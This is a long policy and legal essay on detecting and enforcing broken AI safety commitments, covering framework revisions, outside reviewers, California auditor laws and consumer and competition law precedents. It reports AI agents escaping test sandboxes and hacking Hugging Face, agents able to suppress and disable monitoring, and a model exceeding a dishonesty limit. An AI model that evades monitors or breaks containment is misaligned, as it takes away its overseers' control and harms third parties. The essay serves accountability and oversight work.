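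In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the head of the same team had left the role weeks earlier. His departure became public when he announced on LinkedIn that he was now an intern on a healthcare project. OpenAI told Obsolete that a committee called the Safety Advisory Group now handled all governance of this work. The company published the second version of its Preparedness Framework the same day, shortly after the reporter asked for comment.

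### A worked comparison

The pause rule in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good practice case because both versions are public and the change was large. The first step is to break each version into the same parts.

| Part of the clause | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards | A "highly capable" model, in certain situations involving competitors |
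| Promise | Not to train or deploy it | To delay it |
| End point | Safeguards that keep the risks acceptable | A strong argument that the risk is contained or, if Anthropic was ahead, the loss of its lead |
| Way out | A rival at or near the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | None needed outside those situations |

The next step is to look for a date. Neither version has a deadline, and Anthropic did not say it would bring the old rule back later, so the change is not a deferral.

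Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy weakens version 2.2. A clarification would leave Anthropic's duties the same in every case, but they differ in at least one. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could help a team make biological weapons far worse than COVID-19, its safeguards are not good enough, and no rival has a similar model. Under version 2.2, Anthropic must hold the model back. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay only models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and this model might be no better at AI research than earlier ones. Anthropic might well hold it back anyway, but it no longer promises to.

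Anthropic also added Risk Reports in version 3.0. They count in a fair assessment of the whole document, but they don't change the verdict on this clause. Neither does the fact that Anthropic made the change openly, which commentators sometimes get wrong. *AI Safety Promises Are Changing*, a blog post by the consultancy Quantilus, described Anthropic as having "quietly rewired its approach", although the company had announced the rewrite with a long explanation.

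The method works less well when people disagree about what the old words meant. If OpenAI wrote into its framework that the misalignment safeguards apply only to models with long-range autonomy, it would call the change a clarification, while Adler and Mowshowitz, who found the original wording clear, would call it a weakening. Changes to recurring deadlines are also hard to classify. Anthropic's move from testing every three months to every six seems better labeled a weakening than a deferral, because although the company kept its promise to test, it halved the number of tests it owed, even if each test improved.

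### Checking a safety report against the framework

A company can also fail to follow its framework without changing it. To check this, an outsider needs the model's release date, the version of the framework in force that day, and the model's safety report. The outsider notes which thresholds the company says the model reached, looks up what the framework required at those thresholds, and searches the report for each requirement.

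The date of each version matters because a later one may be looser, and someone who checks against the wrong text can miss a breach. The applicable version was easy to identify in xAI's case, because the company released a coding model that exceeded its limit on dishonesty a week after adopting that limit.

Outsiders can make this check only if the company has published a report. For Google's updated Deep Think, they had only a spokesperson's answers. A model that a company uses only internally may have no public report. Even a full report contains only what the company chose to record, so a reader can spot a missing safeguard more easily than a badly designed test.

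### Outside reviewers

Reviewers with inside access can test claims that readers have to take on trust. METR (2026) lists two external reviews it published of sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The first, on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings. The second, on 5 November, covered automated research and found that the public version understated how fast Anthropic was speeding up, which nobody could have learned by comparing public documents.

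The terms reviewers accept determine how much they can tell the public. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

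OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some previous evaluations, the reviewers could not disclose the redactions on their own. OpenAI told them that it had patched the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

METR used a better arrangement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redacted material contained nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers therefore learn from METR whether the redacted material matters, even though they can't see it.

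Control over access may influence reviewers as much as payment does, because a company can decline to invite critical reviewers back even if it never paid them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators more access, but these commitments are voluntary too. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", excluding some subjects such as model architectures, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on 12 September that his company would also expand outside evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

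### California's two auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to make outside reviewers more trustworthy. One of them, Senate Bill 813, covers "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write the criteria for recognising these organisations and the procedures for suspending them by January 2028. The agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. Companies may pay an organisation market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

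The law does not require any developer to hire an auditor. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

Assembly Bill 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with Californian law to register with the state from January 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars these auditors from auditing their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company on the subject being audited in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but lawmakers dropped that rule.

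The auditor must report whether the company followed its own safety standards, where these are within the audit's scope, and list any gaps in the auditor's access. This is close to what a regulator would want to know about a broken commitment, but the law requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, not to the state or the public. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years, so an investigator who already suspects a problem will have records to request.

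### Audits against a weak standard

A company will probably pass an audit against an undemanding document. Gallagher's example is Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An audit might well find that Anthropic had complied with the framework, but that finding would reveal little about whether its models were safe.

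California could have done more about this. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that earlier drafts of the bill would have created a commission on AI standards and safety. Lawmakers removed the commission in late August, along with instructions for the state to develop minimum standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal in a letter. The bill still requires convening working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts, to help identify standards.

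Someone investigating a broken promise first needs to know whether the company did what it said. An audit can establish that even if the promise was modest, though Gallagher is right that following a weak rule is poor evidence of safety. A reviewer can also work without a standard, as METR did when it checked Anthropic's public claims against internal evidence.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher cites, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed rules is a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher largely accepts this. On the harder question of who should write better standards, Gallagher looks to American accounting, where a private expert board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it, though no such body exists for AI.

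California lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Singer and colleagues (2026) support this approach in *Trust but Verify* but concede that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation. Checking can expose a false claim but can't make a modest promise more demanding.

### Staff as a source

Employees can reveal things that never appear in a published document. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter by twenty House Democrats that cited The New York Times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the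 warnings when it replied to an earlier letter in August.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). But much useful contact between staff and outsiders is more ordinary than whistleblowing, and a dispute at OpenAI has shown that it can be risky.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026. The Hindustan Times traces the firings to a leak investigation. The Information, a technology news site, had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood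 Research.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, which the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length, described a breach of trust beyond what the three had admitted in an open letter. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside safety auditors at the company. It did not say what information it was accusing the researchers of mishandling.

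The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the company had fired him over how he communicated with METR and had put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she opened one message by mistake, reported it, and had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong.

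The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a company may have good legal reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal, and labs have secrets to protect. But he is sceptical of OpenAI because of its record. In an earlier case, Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board.

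The effect on other staff doesn't depend on which account is true. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. None of the three claims to have leaked evidence of a broken promise, so the case is more relevant to routine contact with reviewers than to classic whistleblowing. Losing that contact may be worse for detection, since outside reviewers need insiders to tell them where to look. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help in either case.

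### Compulsory demands

A regulator or court that can order a company to hand over documents can obtain emails, test logs and drafts without relying on the company's goodwill or on an employee willing to risk their career. A company that refuses or lies may face penalties. The House Democrats used no such power in their letter of 29 October, so OpenAI was free to decline their requests. They asked the company to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight existed.

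California's attorney general, who alleges that OpenAI withheld information, can seek documents through the courts, and the EU's AI Office can request them from developers of general-purpose AI models. But investigators have to know roughly what to ask for, may have to keep the answers confidential, and can't recover messages that were automatically deleted. They also need a reason to start investigating, which often comes from someone who compared two versions of a web page or from an employee who spoke to outsiders.

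## Consumer-protection law: a broken promise as deception

Consumer-protection law forbids a company to mislead people about its voluntary safety commitments, though it does not force the company to keep them. Suppose a developer advertises that it tests every model in a sealed environment, and some businesses choose its product partly for that reason. An investigator then finds that staff skipped the sealed environment for half the models. A consumer-protection authority can sue even though no law required sealed testing, because the advertisement was false and could have influenced customers.

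A consumer-protection authority doesn't have to show that the company owed anyone the testing it promised, so it can act even though a voluntary commitment is not a contract. However, a developer can lower its legal risk by promising less.

### What an authority has to prove

In the US, section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company's statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be "material", meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material.

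The FTC does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer relied on the claim. It looks at the overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline. This could matter for OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, which did not state an important qualification until page 29. But the FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to reasonable customers, and few people read a safety report before subscribing to a chatbot.

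A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive. To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under section 5, so it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, so the state can use the UCL to sue over breaches of many statutes. Courts often decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in everyday speech, because the state only has to show that members of the public are likely to be deceived. Private plaintiffs must have lost money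 or property, but the attorney general can sue without showing that anyone did.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the UCL on 16 November 2026 over its models' break-in at Hugging Face that July. He named both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the for-profit company it controls.

In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI had also said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated environments) strong enough to stop them from escaping and doing damage.

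Much of the evidence against these assurances comes from OpenAI itself. The company says it learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by a coalition of advocates who track OpenAI, points out that the company has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly.

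IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the figure of 80 counts cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. But even minor losses of control are awkward for a company that promised constant oversight.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. That is normally legal, but the allegation helps the state because OpenAI had told the public that its safeguards were in place. If staff did not follow the rules behind those safeguards, the public statement was misleading, whatever the rules required.

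The link to consumers may be the hardest part of the deception claim. The people most obviously harmed were at Hugging Face, and their harm did not come from believing a statement about OpenAI's sandboxes. Bonta can answer that the UCL protects the public from misleading statements whether or not anyone lost money. Business customers, who give AI agents access to their systems, might also care a great deal about how well OpenAI controls those agents, though an ordinary ChatGPT user might not.

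The case could also lead other developers to publish less, because Bonta relies on reports that OpenAI chose to publish, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. But he also accuses OpenAI of hiding information. He served a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

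### The nuisance claim and SB 53

Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. He argues that unsafe testing puts anyone who depends on connected computers at risk, and that this risk outweighs the testing's social value. The claim does not depend on any promise, so it could succeed even if the court finds OpenAI's statements too vague to mislead anyone. But the state would have to persuade a judge to apply an old doctrine to software testing, and to treat a risk of future attacks as a nuisance now.

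The complaint contains no separate claim under SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks. Its caption cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute. SB 53 could still support the argument that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" under the UCL, but may not fit the facts well. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 largely covers models deployed outside the company, but the July incident happened during internal testing. A claim about misleading statements avoids that problem because it covers whatever OpenAI told the public about its tests.

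### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement), and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

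The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each and held both named defendants liable, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a false claim reached as a violation. By that count, if a million Californians were misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant, although a judge can set the penalty far lower. The order to change its testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than a fine near the low end of this range.

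OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that California seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the big labs had found. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and set up a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

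OpenAI's point about other labs has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have found that their own models broke into outside systems. But a company can't defend a misleading statement by showing that its rivals have the same problem. If the whole industry knew how hard these models were to contain, promises of strict control might be harder to justify. OpenAI's reply is stronger against the nuisance claim, where a court has to decide what counts as unreasonable testing. No court has ruled on any of the allegations yet.

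### Other states' cases

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. He accuses the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe (Fortune, 2026). His complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum.

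Florida's case fits consumer law more naturally, because a parent may rely on that page when deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT. The case is also further from the commitments companies made in Washington and Seoul, which mainly concerned severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT before California filed its case about testing.

Fifteen attorneys general, most of them from Republican-led states, responded to the July incident with a letter instead. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They argued that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The letter is not binding,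 but destroying records after receiving it would be risky for OpenAI.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California and Delaware also have more direct power over OpenAI, because the company began as a nonprofit and state attorneys general supervise charities. When OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), both attorneys general reviewed the plan and used their power to object as leverage to obtain promises from the company.

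Bonta signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI that October. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection on largely the same conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists those conditions. These commitments are binding because a regulator accepted them in return for something OpenAI needed. The table lists the main safety and oversight terms beside Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment.

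| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Advocates' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission of benefiting humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests | Potentially noncompliant, given the July incident and others |
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Compliant |
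| Independence | The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, and another director must do the same within a year | Chair in place; the other director not yet named, with the deadline in late October |
| Resources | The company gives the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | Potentially noncompliant; no public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Reporting | A public report on progress towards the mission at least once a year, and regular meetings with the attorney general | First report not yet published; meetings presumed to be taking place |

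Not For Private Gain campaigned for tougher terms, so it is not a neutral judge. Its doubts about safety decisions are inferences from bad outcomes, because the public can't see what the directors considered. But its assessment is the most detailed available, and it credits OpenAI where the evidence allows.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a court case between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested the delay of two models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not pushed back. The public does not know which models were delayed or what worried the committee. Nobody has said whether the committee knew before the July incident about OpenAI's earlier containment failures.

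The California agreement is easier to enforce than a promise on a website. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Bonta kept all his other powers, and he agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. The agreement sets no fines, though, so he would probably have to ask the court to order OpenAI to comply.

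Some of the terms are weak. OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before the nonprofit approves a change of control or a change to the company's mission, which gives him a short delay but no explicit veto. It must also give him advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. OpenAI could argue that the notice term lets it weaken the committee after telling him, although under the same paragraph the committee "will continue to have" its powers. OpenAI also commits to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers, but almost any measure would satisfy that term.

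By September 2026 neither attorney general had publicly enforced the terms. Bonta's November case doesn't rely on them, since his two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. Yet he wrote in his newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That is close to accusing OpenAI's directors of considering the wrong things, but to prove a breach of the agreement he would need evidence of what they weighed in their decisions, such as board minutes. He can compare what OpenAI said with what happened to prove that it misled the public.

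### Rewriting the terms afterwards

In the cases so far, a company allegedly failed to do what it said while the statement still stood. The leading American example of a company changing its statement is the FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme.

Gateway's privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 the company began renting the information to marketers, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children. It then rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it had already collected, without telling the customers.

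The FTC accused Gateway of deceiving people by renting the information while the old promise stood, and of acting unfairly by applying the new terms retroactively. It also accused Gateway of deceiving customers by failing to tell them about the change, even though the old policy had promised to do so. Gateway settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory. The company agreed not to apply such changes to old information unless customers actively consented, and it gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

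In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that the same reasoning applied to them. It wrote that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it loosened its data practices, for instance by starting to train AI on customers' data, and told customers only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms. The warning was a blog post that created no new rule, and a later commission could read the law differently.

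The ban on retroactive changes doesn't fit safety frameworks well. Gateway's customers had already handed over something that the company could misuse under the new terms. When a developer loosens a safety framework, it normally changes how it will treat its next model, and its customers can leave. The closest equivalent might be a business that signed a long contract because of the old safeguards and can't easily leave.

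Gateway's broken promise to notify customers is more useful to a regulator. The Seoul commitments include a similar promise, which a signatory would break by quietly revising its framework. The regulator would still have to show that the change mattered to consumers.

### Italy's settlement with DeepSeek

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, because its chatbot did not warn users clearly or immediately enough that it could produce "hallucinations", meaning inaccurate, misleading or invented answers. DeepSeek offered to make the warnings clearer and easier to notice. The authority made these commitments binding and announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case without finding an infringement.

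Under Italy's consumer code, a company that breaks such commitments can be fined up to €10 million, and the authority can reopen the case. DeepSeek avoided a finding against it, and the authority got a quick change that it can enforce without proving the original allegation.

The case concerned an omission, not a broken promise. The settlement did not limit how many false answers DeepSeek's chatbot could give. Consumer authorities can check a warning by looking at a screen, so a warning suits this kind of settlement much better than a promise to keep a dangerous model under control.

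### Vague promises

A company that says it "takes safety seriously" has said almost nothing that a court could find false. American courts often dismiss such language as puffery, meaning praise too general for a reasonable customer to rely on. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private suit over harm to a ChatGPT user whose mental state was deteriorating, quotes Altman's reply to a warning from OpenAI's safety researchers, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it". The complaint calls this a hollow assurance, which may be right, but the reply contains no fact that the lawyers could disprove. Their allegation that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week is much easier to check.

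Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct if it tells them it is bound by the code. The commitment must be "not aspirational but … firm and … capable of being verified", and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision.

A set of voluntary safety commitments could arguably count as a code of conduct. The promise to publish a safety framework by a particular summit would then probably be firm enough, but a promise to empower trust and safety teams would not. The rule might not apply, however, to a company that signed the commitments and never mentioned them to its customers.

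### Promises about the future

A failed prediction or plan is not automatically deceptive. The authority usually has to show that the company did not mean to keep the promise when it made it, or had no reasonable basis for it. xAI broke its Seoul commitment by publishing its full safety framework six months late, but the delay does not prove that it never meant to meet the deadline. An internal message showing that nobody had started work would help the authority's case, which is another reason compulsory demands for documents matter.

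Promises about continuing practice are a stronger basis for a deception claim. xAI's honesty rule, for example, was already in force when the company released a coding model that scored over the rule's limit. An authority could treat the rule as a statement about how xAI chose which models to release, without having to prove what anyone intended months earlier. xAI would reply that the rule never covered coding models, and the authority would have to show that reasonable readers thought it did and that they cared.

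### Changes announced in advance

An authority has the weakest case under consumer law when a company openly announces a change before it takes effect. Anthropic did roughly this in February 2026, when it dropped its implied promise to pause. After that, a customer who read the policy could no longer expect a pause. Gateway, by contrast, changed what it could do with information its customers had already given it, and did not tell them.

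An authority could still look at the period before the announcement. If a company goes on advertising a promise after its leaders have privately decided to drop it, it may mislead customers. Williams and Freund's criticism of how Anthropic presented its pause commitment is a starting point for such a case. But the old policy contained an exception for competitors and warned that Anthropic might revise it, so a court could well decide that a reasonable reader had been warned. The authority would need evidence of what Anthropic's leaders had decided and when. Even if it won, it could not use deception law to make the company restore the promise.

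## Competition law: binding commitments and how their delays are handled

Competition law can make a company's promise binding, whereas deception law can penalise the company for misleading people about it. When a competition authority suspects that a company is harming competition, the company can offer to change its behaviour. If the authority accepts, it closes the case without proving that anyone broke the law. British and EU authorities have been able to do this since 2004, and some of the companies involved later broke their promises or changed their plans. But the procedure covers only promises that solve a competition problem, and most AI safety promises don't.

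### How an offer becomes binding

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepts commitments under section 31A of the Competition Act 1998. The European Commission does so under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs how it enforces EU competition law.

| Stage | UK, section 31A | EU, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a case | The CMA needs reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement | The Commission opens proceedings and intends to order the company to stop |
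| Stating the concern | The CMA sends the company a summary | The Commission sends a preliminary assessment |
| Offer | The company can make one at any time until the CMA decides whether it broke the law | The company responds to the assessment |
| Consultation | The CMA publishes a notice and considers the replies | The Commission publishes a summary and allows at least a month for comments |
| Acceptance | The CMA must stop investigating and makes no finding | The Commission makes the commitments binding and makes no finding |
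| Variation or release | The CMA can accept new terms that meet its current concerns, or release the company | The Commission can reopen the case if the facts change materially |
| Breach | A court order to comply, a reopened investigation and, under a 2024 Act, fines | A reopened case and fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

This is the same bargain that Italy's authority struck with DeepSeek, and the authority may get more than it could have imposed. In a 2010 case about the diamond producers De Beers and Alrosa, the EU's highest court ruled that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that these may go further than an order could. But the legal question stays open, and anyone the company harmed has no official finding to rely on in court.

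### Microsoft's missing screen

In 2009 the Commission was concerned that Microsoft was harming rival browsers by tying Internet Explorer to Windows. Microsoft committed to show European users a browser choice screen for five years. An update to Windows 7 left the screen out from May 2011 until July 2012, and about 15 million users did not see it. Microsoft apologised and blamed a technical error.

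In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, its first fine for breaking binding commitments. The Commission only had to show that Microsoft had broken its commitment, not that rivals had lost users because the browser choice screen was missing or that tying the browser to Windows was illegal. An honest mistake was no defence because the rules also cover negligence. The fine was about 1% of Microsoft's annual revenue, a tenth of the maximum, partly because the company had cooperated.

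A consumer authority suing over a broken voluntary promise has a much harder job than the European Commission does when enforcing a binding commitment. But binding commitments still need someone to check compliance. The Commission had relied largely on Microsoft's own reports, and Microsoft's breach lasted 14 months.

### Google's promise to remove third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of information that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A third-party cookie comes from a different site, usually because the page contains another company's advert or plug-in, and it lets advertisers follow people around the web. In January 2020 Google announced that it planned to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser within two years and replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools for targeting and measuring adverts with less tracking.

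Google's commitment was voluntary, and it was conditional from the start on the new tools first meeting the needs of users, publishers and advertisers.

| Announced | Google's plan | Date for removing cookies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Remove third-party cookies | Within two years |
| June 2021 | Allow more time for public discussion and for regulators | Mid-2023 to late 2023 |
| July 2022 | Allow more time for testing | From the second half of 2024 |
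| April 2024 | Resolve conflicting feedback and let the CMA study test results | From early 2025, if regulators agreed |
| July 2024 | Keep the cookies and ask users to choose | None |
| April 2025 | Drop the plan to ask users | None |
| October 2025 | Retire many of the replacement tools | None |

Until April 2024 Google had only postponed its promise. In July 2024 it replaced the promise with a weaker one, and nine months later it dropped that too. Google announced every change and gave reasons, some of them good. Regulators were still examining the tools, for instance. But if a company has to keep a promise only once it is satisfied with the conditions, it may never have to keep it.

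### What Google agreed with the CMA

Privacy campaigners wanted third-party cookies gone, but publishers and advertising companies that competed with Google feared losing them. These businesses depended on the cookies to recognise people across websites, while Google could still track users in other ways. In autumn 2020 several of them, including a group called the Movement for an Open Web, complained that Google was abusing a dominant position.

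The CMA opened its case on 7 January 2021 and sent Google a summary of its concerns on 12 February, after Google had indicated it might offer commitments. Google made a formal offer in May. The CMA consulted on it in June, obtained improvements, and consulted again in November. It accepted the final version on 11 February 2022, 13 months after opening the case (CMA, *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google*, 2022).

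The binding commitments had a six-year term. Google had to consult outsiders and publish test results, involve the CMA in designing and testing the tools, and avoid designing them to favour its own advertising business. It also agreed to limit how it combined people's data for advertising. It had to observe a standstill of at least 60 days before removing any cookies. During that time, the CMA could reopen the investigation and impose temporary measures if it still had concerns.

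Google reported to the CMA every quarter. With the CMA's approval, it appointed ING Bank as monitoring trustee to check compliance with the rules on data and discrimination, and a specialist firm later helped with the technical work. The CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes* records no breach reported by the trustee. This supervision was much closer than any AI company has accepted for a safety framework, and far better than relying on the company's own reports, as the Commission did with Microsoft.

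The CMA thought Google's early announcements were likely to be an abuse in themselves, because they left the market unsure what would replace the cookies. So a dominant company can create a competition problem just by announcing a plan.

### Why the CMA released Google

Google's delays didn't break its binding commitments, which set no date for removing cookies. After Google changed its plan in July 2024, the CMA asked the industry for its views. In September, the CMA concluded that its own concerns remained, since many users might still turn the cookies off when asked. Google and the CMA discussed new terms for months, while the old ones stayed in force and Google kept reporting.

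After also dropping the choice screen, Google asked the CMA on 7 May 2025 to release it from its commitments. The Competition Act lets the CMA release a company simply because it asks, but the CMA's guidance generally also requires reasonable grounds to believe that the original concerns no longer arise. A company that wanted a release only because its commitments had become expensive would normally fail that test.

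All fifteen organisations that answered the consultation opposed the release, according to the CMA (2025). Several pointed out that Google had stated only its current plans, without promising anything about the future, and could change its mind again. Some argued that it still had a commercial reason to remove the cookies, or could gradually steer users away from them. Others said the case had always been about more than cookies, because Google had also planned to restrict other information rivals used, such as IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices online).

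The CMA answered that all its concerns depended on Google's plan to remove the cookies. Without that plan, it reasoned, rivals could keep working as before without having to use Google's replacement tools. One of the main tools had been adopted by fewer than 20% of sites. The CMA didn't have to show that the problem could never come back, and it was entitled to rely on Google's statements because it can fine a company for giving it false information. If Google revived the plan, the CMA could open a new case.

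On 17 October 2025 it released Google from the binding commitments, more than two years early. Google announced the same day that it was retiring many of the tools.

The decision seems right under the legal test, but the objectors had reason to doubt Google's assurances. The company had changed its plan five times, and a penalty for false statements doesn't help if a statement is true when the company makes it. The CMA could have kept only a duty to give notice and wait 60 days, but it considered varying the terms and decided that the benefit would not justify the burden of monitoring them. Removing cookies takes a long time to prepare, so the CMA would probably notice a revived plan early enough to act, though its first case took over a year to reach binding commitments.

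### The privacy promise that nobody enforced

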